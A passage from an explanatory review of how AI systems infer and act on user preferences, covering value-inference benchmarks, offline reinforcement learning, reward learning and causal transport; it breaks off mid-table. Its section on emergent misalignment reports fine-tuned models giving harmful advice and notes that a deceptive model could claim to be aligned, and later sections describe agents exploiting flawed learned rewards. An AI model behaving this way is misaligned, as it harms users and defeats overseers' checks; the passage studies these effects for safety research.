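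The most direct criticism comes from *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026), which objects that Community Alignment covers only three non-Western countries (the list includes only two, Brazil and India) and records preferences between generic answers without isolating the values behind them. *PLURAL* instead starts from the Integrated Values Survey, which covers 92 countries. Language models turn each respondent's survey answers into everyday dilemmas, each with one reply that fits the respondent's stated values and one that doesn't. The first release has about 500,000 such pairs, based on 2,000 people in 20 countries.

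This guarantees that each pair differs in a value that survey researchers have named, without relying on a model to think of one. But nobody in the survey chose between those replies. PLURAL assumes that what people tell an interviewer about family or religion predicts what they want from a chatbot, and Zhang and colleagues ran their own survey to avoid that assumption. Fine-tuning on PLURAL brought a model closer to five countries' published cultural profiles than the alternatives did, including fine-tuning on Community Alignment. In the human evaluation, however, people judged which answer was more typical of their country, not which one they would want, so a model could do well on that test and still produce no answer that suits someone whose values are unusual where they live.

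## Language models guessing a person's values from a few choices

Offering people the missing answers helps only if the value those answers express can be separated from their other features. Suppose that in every set of options, the routine that kept the cleaning robot's camera out of the study was also the quietest, and the customer with the confidential files always chose it. Those choices fit a wish for privacy and a wish for quiet equally well. Reward models trained on correlated features have the same problem. But a language model given the choices in its prompt has already learned a lot about people from other text, and its prediction depends on that learning when the choices fit more than one value.

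*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models predict a user's choices from the user's values or from surface traits of the options. For example, a user might always prefer options that pair harm avoidance with formal language over options that pair justice with informal language. The model then has to predict whether this user would choose harm avoidance with informal language or justice with formal language.

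### How the benchmark pairs values with traits

The benchmark uses eleven values. Six come from the philosopher W. D. Ross's list of moral duties, including honesty, justice and making up for past wrongs. The other five come from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values, including tradition and universalism, which is concern for everyone's welfare. Ashkinaze and colleagues call these values deep because people endorse them on reflection. They borrow this idea from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished what people want from what they want to want.

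For the surface traits, GPT-4o proposed pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. The researchers removed duplicates, which left 38 pairs, and kept 20 that people rated as shallow, fairly neutral and widely applicable.

Each question describes a choice between two AI agents in one of eight areas, such as law or healthcare. In one series, a user choosing legal assistants always picks the agent that avoids causing harm and sends frequent updates over the one that corrects past errors and reports only when necessary. The test question then offers one agent that avoids causing harm but reports only when necessary, and another that corrects past errors and sends frequent updates.

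There are 400 such series, 50 in each area. Ashkinaze and colleagues showed the models 5, 20 or 40 of the user's past choices and followed each set with ten test questions, for 12,000 questions in total. Each question had its own prompt, and the model could answer only "Option A" or "Option B".

The researchers checked their materials in three studies with crowdworkers. In the first, 28 people rated whether pairs of values or traits differed deeply or superficially. Excluding undecided ratings, their answers matched the researchers' labels 70 percent of the time, or 91 percent when counting only the 20 selected traits. The 91 percent figure is inflated because the researchers had used the same ratings to select those traits.

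In the second study, 20 people learned which value a user preferred and then predicted the user's choice. Of their 200 answers, 91 percent matched the intended choice. In the third, 21 people matched descriptions of agents to the value and trait each was meant to express, with 98 percent accuracy. No human participants took the split test itself.

### Nine models followed the trait more often than the value

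On average, the models' predictions followed the value 30 percent of the time. Every model scored significantly below the 50 percent expected from guessing. In follow-up experiments on about 1,300 of the questions, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked the models to write a short rationale first, or told them to go by the user's underlying values rather than shallow preferences.

| Model | Standard question | Rationale first | Told to follow values |
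|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| All nine | 30% | 25% | 33% |

Larger models followed the value slightly less often overall, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of five pairs from the same family and lower in the other two. Models followed the value less often when they wrote a rationale, apparently because the rationales often mentioned the surface traits.

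All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier. Nobody appears to have published results for models released in 2026, so it is unclear whether current models show the same tendency.

### The examples can't favour either reading

The user's choices don't rule out either answer, so the 30 percent shouldn't be read as an accuracy score. Let *v* be how strongly the user prefers one value to the other, and *s* how strongly they prefer one trait to the other. In every example, one option has both the preferred value and the preferred trait, so the choice depends only on *v* + *s*. In the test, one option has the preferred value and the other has the preferred trait, so the choice depends on *v* − *s*.

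With *v* = 3 and *s* = 1, the Bradley-Terry formula gives a 98 percent chance of each example choice and an 88 percent chance that the user follows the value in the test. With *v* = 1 and *s* = 3, the chance of each example choice is still 98 percent, but the chance of following the value falls to 12 percent.

Both readings of the person's values make the example choices equally probable, so by Bayes' rule, no number of such choices changes the model's prior odds between the two readings.

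Ashkinaze and colleagues report that more examples did not help models, which scored 31 percent with the fewest examples and 30 percent with 20 or 40. One would expect such flat scores if the benchmark measures prior leanings.

The score doesn't show how strong those leanings are, though. A model that assigned the trait reading a probability of 51 percent and always gave the more probable answer would score zero. The models also had no option to mark the choices as ambiguous. People in the second validation study could answer "unsure", although they rarely did. An assistant acting on someone's behalf would often do better to recognise the ambiguity and ask than to make either guess.

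### When the surface reading is a sensible guess

Someone choosing software may well care more about how often it interrupts them than about whether it prioritizes avoiding harm over correcting errors, since most people want it to do both. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that values don't always guide choices and that predicting the value-based option isn't always reasonable. They suggest that differences between models, or changes over time, may be more useful than the raw scores.

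The wording may also have favoured the traits. The instructions for writing the descriptions banned the names of the values but not those of the traits, so a description could state that an agent gives frequent updates, while the reader had to infer that it valued avoiding harm. The scores for individual values partly fit this explanation. Models followed tradition most often, 51 percent of the time, and its definition mentions culture and religion, which are easy to spot in a text. Self-improvement, which is vaguer in an AI agent, had one of the lowest scores. But universalism, which is also abstract, came second at 42 percent, so how easily a value can be spotted probably doesn't fully explain the scores.

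If models misread the value in some examples, more examples should have pushed them further towards the trait. Suppose a model misreads the value in one example in twenty but always recognises the trait. The chance that no example seems to contradict the value reading is 77 percent with five examples and 13 percent with 40. Scores fell by only about one point, so occasional misreading is unlikely to be the main cause. A model that gave the value too little weight in every example would not move further towards the trait as examples were added.

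*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (2023), an older experiment, gave GPT-3 models examples in which two features of a text predicted its label equally well. The models were strongly biased towards sentiment over punctuation, and instructions often failed to override a strong bias. So language models aren't always biased towards the more superficial feature. Frequent updates and formal address are meaningful in a way that punctuation usually isn't, and which feature a model uses may depend on how useful each one was for predicting text in training.

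Even when the question told models to follow the user's underlying values, and so had an intended answer, they gave that answer only 33 percent of the time. But when told which value a user preferred, they picked the matching option 95 percent of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues conclude that models struggle to work out which value lies behind a set of choices.

That seems plausible, but the traits sometimes suggest other values. One description in the benchmark praises frequent updates for their "transparency". A model told to follow underlying values might reasonably infer that this user values transparency and choose the agent that reports often. The validation studies checked that each description expressed its intended value and trait, but not whether it also expressed other values. One could test this by naming the user's preferred value before offering the split pair. If models then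 chose correctly, the difficulty would lie in inferring the value, not in acting on it.

### What a human baseline would add

Without human answers to the split test, 50 percent is only the score expected from random guessing. If people followed the value 80 percent of the time, the models' leanings would differ sharply from those of the people they are supposed to understand, but if people followed it 30 percent of the time, the models would be making the same guess as a human assistant.

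But people's guesses about an invented user couldn't be checked against a real preference, because that user has none. A better baseline would use real choices. Researchers could ask people to choose between actual products, find those who consistently picked one pairing of value and trait, and then offer them the split pair. A well-informed assistant should use the share who followed the value as its prior.

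Even that share wouldn't fully determine what the assistant should do. Suppose that, of the customers who always chose the quiet, camera-free routine, 70 percent wanted quiet and the rest wanted privacy. Guessing "quiet" would be right most often, but filming the confidential files of the other 30 percent could do far more harm than making noise in the homes that wanted quiet. An assistant with accurate probabilities might still keep the camera off until it had asked the customer.

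### Narrow training and familiar characters

Prior leanings also matter in fine-tuning, where further training changes the model itself. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe an effect they first reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment. A model could fit these examples by learning to write insecure code, or by becoming the kind of assistant that harms its users in general.

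The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 percent of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with none for the original model. For example, it suggested a hitman to someone who was fed up with their husband. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment. The rate depends on the questions asked. Their earlier work found a rate of only 6 percent on a wider set of 48 questions.

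Similar misalignment did not appear when the user in the training examples explicitly asked for insecure code, for instance to teach a class. The researchers therefore suspect that the model generalizes the assistant's apparent intent. This control pairs the same behaviour with a different reason, which the Deep Value Benchmark does not do.

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a general explanation. A language model learns to imitate many characters during its original training, and later training selects and refines one of them as the assistant. Insecure code in that later training is evidence for a malicious character, so the model behaves maliciously in other situations too. On this account, emergent misalignment resembles silent projection, because the developers wanted a narrow habit and the model adopted the closest familiar character. Marks and colleagues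 are unsure how complete the account is.

Several experiments support the idea that fine-tuning draws on something already present in the model. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, found directions in a 14-billion-parameter model's internal states that separated a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning cut misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4 percent of its answers misaligned. But removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so it may have had nothing to generalise from. In a separate comparison, the model fine-tuned on insecure code gave no more misaligned answers than one trained on the same code framed as educational.

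In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) induced misalignment in up to 62 percent of answers by strengthening individual internal features. They traced such features to stories about villains in a public collection of training text. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal states before fine-tuning partly predicted how misaligned its answers to particular questions would become.

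None of this shows that the model adopts one coherent character. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned a model separately on six kinds of harmful data. After training on bad medical, financial or sports advice, it picked a description of a misaligned AI as the closer match to itself in at least 96 percent of trials. After training on insecure code, or on bad security or legal advice, it always picked the description of an aligned AI, though it also produced harmful answers. A deceptive character might also claim to be aligned, so these self-descriptions don't rule out a single misaligned character, but they do make it risky to check a model by asking it to describe itself.

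Other explanations don't require a new character. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that narrow fine-tuning erodes a model's safety training. That can't be the full explanation, because Betley and colleagues also found the effect in a model that had never had such training. Nadaf describes the possibility that changes which help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that the model loses some of its ability to keep characters apart. To test this, it suggests fine-tuning a model on harmful data while training it to keep its original answers when it plays other characters. If the assistant still turned malicious while the other characters stayed distinct, collapse would not be necessary for the effect, and the case for a shift to a familiar character would be stronger.

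## Offline learners that stay near their data whatever the reward

Correctly inferring what someone wants is a separate ability from acting on it. The cleaning robot's software might correctly infer how much the customer with the confidential files values privacy and still film the study, because it never learned to clean with the camera off. Behavioural foundation models can fail this way when they can express a reward but lack a good policy for it. The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where a system learns how to act from a fixed record of past behaviour and can't try anything new. Engineers use it where trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or driving.

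### How an action nobody tried can look best

Many offline learners estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. A standard rule computes it from the immediate reward and the value of the next state *s*′:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$

The maximum covers every action available in *s*′, including those that nobody took there. The learner has to estimate the values of those actions by extrapolating from other cases, and no data can correct an estimate that is too high. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this extrapolation error.

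Suppose the robot is in the hallway and can return to its dock, which is worth 4, or go on to the study, which gives no reward itself. The company's records from the study contain only vacuuming, worth 2, so they have no example of wiping the desk there. Wiping it would scatter the papers, for a reward of −10, but customers liked wiping in kitchens, so the software estimates its value at 6. With γ at 0.9, going to the study seems to be worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, which is more than docking. The robot goes in and wipes the desk, for an actual return of −9. The software's estimate for the hallway was also wrong, although the records covered both actions there. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how errors spread backwards through learning in this way.

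A robot that could experiment would correct its estimate after wiping the desk once. An offline learner can't do this, and choosing the action with the highest estimate favours actions it has overestimated. If ten untried actions are all worth 0 and the software's estimates of them have random errors with a standard deviation of 2, the highest estimate will average about 3.1, which is enough to beat vacuuming. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes an experiment in which standard algorithms, trained only on a fixed dataset, did worse than the mediocre agent that had produced it, and the gap grew as the dataset got larger.

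### Pessimism

The usual remedy is pessimism, which means assigning low value to actions that the data do not cover. One version subtracts a penalty Γ that grows as the data become thinner:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{r}(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[\hat{V}(s')\big] - \Gamma(s,a)$$

Here *V̂*(*s*′) is the estimated value of the next state. Suppose the penalty Γ is 5/√*n* for an action with *n* records, and an action with no records gets the lowest possible value. If each familiar action has 100 records, its penalty is 0.5. Vacuuming the study is then worth 1.5, going there is worth 0.9 × 1.5 − 0.5 = 0.85, and docking is worth 3.5, so the robot docks. Other versions keep the policy close to the recorded actions or train the network to give unrecorded actions lower values.

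Pessimism greatly reduces how much the data must cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains that a pessimistic learner can compete with any policy that the data cover well, even if they cover other policies badly. For a single choice, if no estimate is off by more than its penalty, the learner's action is worse than the best action by at most twice the best action's penalty. If that penalty is 0.5, the learner loses at most 1.

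The drawback is that the robot will never wipe the desk, even for a customer who would love it. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a pessimistic policy avoids regions that its data covers poorly, even if their true value might be high.

### Agents trained on the wrong reward

Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) found in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* that pessimism can matter more than the reward. They replaced the rewards in standard benchmark datasets with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards multiplied by −1, then trained about 16,000 agents using five algorithms.

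One task is Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that should move forward as fast as it can without falling. Its true reward gives a bonus for every moment upright and for forward speed, so the negated reward penalizes both. Walker is a similar robot with two legs, and HalfCheetah is a running robot whose episodes never end early. The table shows results for ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and an expert scores 100.

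| Source of the data | Data | Imitation | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, half-trained agent | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many stages of training | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, half-trained agent | 62 | 68 | 87 | 77 | 77 | 73 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained agent | 41 | 42 | 51 | 43 | 43 | 41 |
| HalfCheetah, half-trained and expert agents | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

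In the first row, the agents trained on the three wrong rewards all did better than the agent trained on the true one. The agent trained on the negated reward stayed upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, while the agent that produced the data averaged 457.

Part of the advantage over the true reward came from a change in the data. For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues deleted the moments when the robot fell. With the same deletion, the true reward scored 88 in the first row, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it. The deletion, rather than the wrong reward, may also explain why CQL, another popular algorithm, scored 2 on the Walker data with zero reward, compared with 81 with the true reward. Once the falls were deleted, CQL scored 2 with the true reward as well.

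The researchers also tried up to four levels of pessimism for most algorithms and kept whichever scored best on the true task, which someone with only a wrong reward couldn't do. This probably made the results look somewhat better than they would in practice, but it can't explain the whole effect, because choosing among a few settings provides little information about how to hop.

### Staying inside the data

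Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately solves a different problem from the one its designers wrote down. It maximises the reward in the data, r̃, subject to a constraint:

$$\max_{\pi}\; V_{\tilde r}(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_{c}(\pi) \le 0$$

The cost *c* is 1 for any state and action outside the support of the data and 0 inside it, so the constraint requires the policy to stay within the support. The proof relies on the fact that a pessimistic learner seeks a policy that does well under every reward function that agrees with the recorded rewards, whatever values it takes elsewhere. One of those functions heavily penalizes everything outside the data, so a policy that does well under all of them must avoid leaving the support. The researchers call this tendency a survival instinct.

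The paper illustrates this with a grid containing a key, worth +1, and lava, worth −1. Recordings stopped when the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there. Suppose an episode is meant to last ten steps, one recorded run hits the lava at step four, and the learner assumes a loss of 1 for every step without data. With zero rewards, the lava run is worth −6 and the key run is worth 0. With negated rewards, each counted once, the lava run is worth 1 − 6 = −5 and the key run is worth −1. The learner goes for the key either way. In the actual experiment, all three wrong rewards led to the same successful policy, while an agent that copied the recorded actions failed.

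Imitation fails because an action that is common in the data can still lead to states the data don't cover. The pessimistic learner plans ahead to avoid those states, which is why it could outperform imitation without any useful reward.

But staying inside the data helps only if the policies that do so are good. Hopper recordings ended when the robot fell, so the longest runs tended to have the highest scores. All HalfCheetah recordings lasted 1,000 steps, and agents trained there with the wrong rewards did at best about as well as imitation. Adding expert data didn't help, because the agent could stay inside the data whether it ran well or badly. With the wrong rewards, its score fell below the average of the data.

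Designers can create such a bias unintentionally. In a set of robot-arm tasks, Li and colleagues ended each recording when the arm succeeded and marked the last step as final, and a learner treats a final step as lasting forever. On a pushing task, ATAC succeeded 48 percent of the time whether it was trained with the true reward or zero reward, while imitation succeeded 19 percent of the time. They note that the original tasks, where every run lasts 500 steps, would generally not have this bias.

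Good behaviour from an offline learner is weak evidence that it was following the right preference. The researchers recommend also training it on wrong rewards as a control. If the score barely changes, the behaviour came mostly from the data.

### When the data favour something the user does not want

The same mechanism can make a learner safer. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, a pessimistic learner will rarely leave them. On 16 safety tasks, Li and colleagues deleted every unsafe moment from the data and ran ATAC unchanged. It stayed within the safety limit on 9 tasks, while the best specialised method for each task did so on 7.

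Staying near the data is a problem for someone with an unusual preference. Li and colleagues caution that the data may be biased against the user's intention, and then even the right reward would not produce the right behaviour. They add that relabelling the data with a different reward can't easily correct a social bias in it.

This doesn't contradict their claim that offline learning succeeds if *either* the reward is correct or the data have a helpful bias, because that claim assumes that the data cover everything the best policy would do. When some people's preferences are missing from the training data, the behaviour they prefer is also the most likely to be missing.

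The software could learn the weights of the customer with the confidential files exactly and still have the robot film the study. Suppose the fast routine that films the study is worth 1 and the slow one with the camera off is worth 2, and the company has 10,000 records of the first and four of the second. With a penalty of 3/√*n* for a routine with *n* records, the two are worth 0.97 and 0.5, so the robot films the study. Nine records of the slow routine would be just enough to change the robot's choice. With none, the software would assume the worst possible value for that routine, however much the customer cared about privacy. The customer would see the same behaviour as if the software had silently replaced their preference with a familiar one, and asking them more questions about privacy wouldn't help.

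In a theoretical result, *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) likewise splits the gap between a learner and the best policy into one part that comes from the offline data and another from uncertainty about the reward. Better reward labels reduce only the second part. Labels for states that the best policy would visit help most.

How much the reward matters varies across applications. *Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) trained a controller on simulated patients' preferences and tested the effect of reversing preference labels. Performance fell significantly only when all the labels were reversed, and the paper suggests pessimism as a possible reason. That is reassuring if the reversed labels are mistakes, but less so if a patient wants something different from what the data show. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned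 Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025), simple reward labels were enough in easy traffic scenes, but harder scenes with hidden pedestrians needed better ones.

### Learning from ranked failures

If every example of a task is poor, staying close to the examples guarantees a poor result. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) showed that a system can sometimes infer what the demonstrator was trying to do and then do it better. Its method, T-REX, looks for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning looks for one that makes the demonstrations seem nearly optimal.

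T-REX trains a neural network to assign a reward to each moment of a demonstration. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to fit the network to the ranking of the demonstrations, scoring each demonstration by the sum of its rewards.

If three demonstrations of a running robot cover 1, 2 and 3 metres, and longer runs are ranked higher, a reward that rises with distance fits the ranking. That reward also scores a 10-metre run above all three demonstrations, whereas a robot that imitated the best one would stop at 3 metres.

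For most of the Atari games they tested, Brown and colleagues used 12 demonstrations from an agent at different points early in its training. These give only 66 pairs, so they cut 6,000 pairs of shorter clips from them. In each pair, the clip from the better demonstration started no earlier than the other clip. They hid the score and the number of lives from the reward network. A new agent then trained for 50 million frames to maximise the learned reward.

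| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 568 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 13 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 8 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | 2,167 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | −21 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 150 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 0 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 88 |

T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. It also did so with two of three simulated running robots at every level of demonstration quality, but not consistently with the third. T-REX still performed well on Hopper when about 15 percent of the ranked pairs were in the wrong order. When paid online workers ranked the Atari demonstrations, they agreed with the true order for only 63 to 88 percent of pairs, but T-REX still beat the demonstrator in five games.

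A high score doesn't always mean that the learned reward was right. The researchers compared the learned reward with the true score on runs better than any demonstration, and found that it extrapolated accurately in five games. It didn't in Q*bert, where the agent discovered that it could score repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge, which no demonstration showed. In Pong the network had learned to reward long games, and in Hero the agent scored nothing.

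T-REX extends a preference further in a direction in which the demonstrations already varied. The customer with the confidential files would need a different kind of extension, because a ranking of runs that all used the camera can't be used to work out what the camera is worth. T-REX also needed new experience for the second ability, acting on the preference. Its reward came from a fixed set of demonstrations, but the agent then had 50 million frames to discover behaviour that earned it. A pessimistic offline learner with the same reward and only those 12 demonstrations would probably have stayed much closer to them.

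### High accuracy and bad behaviour

Extrapolating a trend works only if the network has found the right trend. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues, including Brown (2022), tested this in three simulated tasks: reaching a target with an arm, feeding a person with a spoon, and scratching an itch. They fitted rewards to 52,326 comparisons, and the input contained enough information to express the true reward. One agent then maximised the learned reward and another the true one.

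| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the bad behaviour scored higher under the learned reward than the behaviour of the agent trained on the true reward did, so poor optimisation alone does not explain the agents' failure.

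In the feeding task, nearly all the recorded spoons approached the mouth from the front. Let *d* be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, negative if it is behind. The true preference is for a small |*d*|, but on such data a reward of −*d* ranks the runs in the same order. Both rank *d* = 5 above *d* = 20. But at *d* = −10 the second reward is +10, higher than the 0 for reaching the mouth, and the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head.

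Correlated qualities cause the same kind of error in reward models for text, but here the agent's search for high rewards takes it away from the training data, to cases that the test comparisons rarely include. Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant inputs, such as joint angles in the reaching task, increased this drift. Removing them improved behaviour drastically but test accuracy only slightly. They suggest broader data and repeated questions to the user as ways to separate the real cause from its correlates.

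A pessimistic learner, which is penalised for unfamiliar behaviour, would probably have kept the spoon in front of the face. But the penalty would also have ruled out much of what made T-REX successful, because it applies equally to good and bad extrapolations.

### Wider data and known symmetries

Work from 2025 and 2026 has looked for ways to go further without giving up the protection. One way is to collect more varied data. In *Generalizing Beyond Suboptimality*, van Remmerden, Bukhsh and Zhang (2025) trained a pessimistic learner to schedule factory jobs so that the last one finishes as early as possible. Even the best of their random schedules took 28 percent longer than the best known solutions, but a learner trained on them produced schedules only 10.7 percent longer than those solutions. The same learner trained on much better schedules, from a genetic algorithm, produced schedules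 13.1 percent longer.

The random data contained 7.7 times as many distinct state-action pairs as data from simple scheduling rules. Across eight datasets, the learner's performance correlated strongly with this coverage but not with the quality of the schedules. The learner could join good steps from different bad schedules, and the data included enough bad steps for it to learn which ones to avoid.

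Li and colleagues had warned that diverse data can hurt by making a learner more sensitive to errors in the reward. The two findings are compatible. In scheduling, the reward measures exactly how much each step delays the finish, and every schedule has the same number of steps, so length can't accidentally indicate quality. When van Remmerden and colleagues gave recordings a 10 percent chance of ending at each step, the random data became the worst source, at 39 percent, compared with 27 percent for the simple rules. Random data also came last when they used a cruder reward, though the differences were within the variation between runs. Wide coverage therefore gives the inferred preference more control over behaviour, which an unusual customer needs if the inference is right.

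Another approach is to tell the learner which differences don't matter. In *Generalization in offline RL*, Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026) studied a two-jointed arm whose shoulder can sit anywhere on a circle and whose hand must reach the centre. They trained networks on four shoulder positions, 90 degrees apart, and tested them on others. When the pessimism was the same in all four positions, the networks scored 0.99 out of about 1 on new positions, even if the pessimism understated values by up to ten times the maximum return. When it differed between positions, the networks scored 0.73 with a hundredth of that amount and 0.23 with the full amount. The researchers also prove, for infinitely wide networks, that pessimism of any size can be harmless if it respects the symmetry of the task.

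Real data rarely cover every position equally, so the researchers recorded data in one position and added a training term that made the policy respond identically to rotated copies of each situation. With poor-quality data, this raised the score on new positions from 0.32 to 0.85. Ordinary training on rotated copies gave a score of 0.61.

This does extend beyond the recorded positions, but the researchers supplied the symmetry, and a wrong one could erase a preference. If the cleaning robot's company assumed that all rooms are interchangeable, its software would treat the study like the kitchen. *ISEP* (2026) tries to expand the range of actions directly, and reports finding better actions beyond the data without sacrificing safety. It still needs a suitable reward to determine which actions are better.

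Pessimism can also discard useful knowledge about an unfamiliar case. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) considers a language model that has produced two different answers to a new question. At least one is good, but the training data don't show which. A pessimistic scorer scores each answer separately by its worst case, so both get zero and it can't return either, although a random pick would be right at least half the time. If the system showed the user both zeros, they could serve as a request for help.

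## Predicting an agent's preferences in conditions never observed

A pessimistic learner assumes the worst about anything its data don't cover. Statisticians have more informative methods, which work out what the data imply about the uncovered cases and which assumptions that requires. They developed these methods largely for medicine, where researchers test a treatment on one group of people and doctors want to use it on another. Similar reasoning can show how far an agent's past behaviour determines what it would choose in a new situation.

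### Marking what differs between two settings

Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, represent the assumptions as a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second. A selection diagram adds square nodes labelled S, each with an arrow into a variable whose mechanism (the process that sets its value) may differ between the two settings. A variable with no such arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both settings, and these assumptions allow a result to carry over from one to the other. If S nodes point to every variable, an experiment in one setting doesn't help predict results in the other.

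In their main example, researchers run a randomised trial in Los Angeles and want to know how the treatment would work in New York, where people are older. The diagram has an S node pointing to age and none pointing to the outcome, so the effect at each age is the same in both cities. The simplest transport formula then applies:

$$P^*(y \mid do(x)) = \sum_z P(y \mid do(x), z)\, P^*(z)$$

Here *do*(*x*) means that everyone receives treatment *x*, *z* runs over the age groups, and the star marks New York. Suppose the treatment raises recovery by 10 percentage points in younger people and 30 in older people. If half the people in Los Angeles are older, the average effect there is 20 points. If 80 percent of New Yorkers are older, the average effect in New York is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points. The same formula gave the estimate that 65 percent of the robot company's customers in a second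 city would choose the camera-free routine.

The formula can give the wrong answer if *z* is only a proxy for the variable that matters. Suppose neither city recorded age, but both recorded proficiency in a language, which is related to age and has no influence on the treatment. In Los Angeles, 80 percent of older people and 20 percent of younger people are proficient, which comes to half the city. In New York, 68 percent of people are proficient. New York's population may be older, in which case the true effect there is 26 points. Or the two cities may have the same age distribution and New Yorkers may learn the language younger, in which case the true effect is 20 points. Using proficiency in the formula gives 22 points, which is wrong in both cases, and the recorded data can't show which explanation is right.

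Working from home could be such a proxy. If most people who worked from home in the first city were lawyers with client files, and most who did in the second were call-centre staff, the 70 percent rate would not apply in the second city.

Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, once we fix the treatment and know those variables, none of the marked differences affects the outcome. The formula above is valid for any S-admissible variables that the treatment doesn't change. If the treatment does change them, as a drug might change cholesterol, the weights have to come from the values that people in the new setting would have under the treatment.

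Deciding where the S nodes go takes knowledge from outside the data, and Pearl and Bareinboim accept that this knowledge may be only partly available. They remark that researchers prefer to "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private". Researchers who draw a selection diagram at least state their assumptions openly.

### When the study left some people out

If the Los Angeles trial enrolled nobody over 65, the transport formula has no estimated effect to apply to New Yorkers of that age. Such failures of positivity can affect narrow groups. *Regularizing Extrapolation in Causal Inference* (2025) transports a trial of treatments for opioid addiction that did not cover Hispanic women who had used both amphetamines and benzodiazepines.

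In *Transportability without positivity*, Zivich, Edwards and colleagues (2023) compare the options using the example of a clinic that wants more of its patients to get tested for sexually transmitted infections. The clinic could text them an offer of a home testing kit or an invitation to walk in, and it has data from a trial of both messages at another clinic. The researchers deleted all the women from a real trial, which left 1,016 men, while 57 percent of the clinic's simulated patients were women. This created a positivity failure in a case where they could check the true answer. Of the men offered a kit, 53 percent got tested within six weeks, compared with 21 percent of those invited to walk in.

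The clinic could narrow the population and estimate the effect for men only. It would still have to choose a message for women, and offering kits only to men might widen a gap in testing between the sexes. Narrowing is common in practice. *Mapping the local effectiveness of mass drug administration for malaria* extended a trial's results to 129 of Senegal's 433 communes, but gave no estimate for 57 others because they were more densely populated than the trial site. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) proposes a milder version that adjusts the target population on only some characteristics, without discarding anyone.

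The researchers could also drop gender from the analysis, but they would then be assuming that the kits help women exactly as much as men. That is hard to defend if they included gender because they thought it mattered. It is also close to silent projection, because it uses men's responses in place of women's and the result looks like an ordinary estimate for the whole clinic.

Zivich and colleagues prefer to fit a statistical model to the men and then shift its predictions for women, using two numbers that the trial can't supply: how much more or less often women get tested in general, and how differently they respond to the kit. These numbers have to come from other studies or from experts. The analysis draws them from a range of plausible values, so uncertainty about them widens the final interval. Dropping gender also makes an assumption about both numbers, because it is the special case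 in which they are exactly zero.

They tested the options on simulated data in which the kits raised testing by 21.7 points:

| Approach | Average error | Width of 95% interval | Intervals containing the truth |
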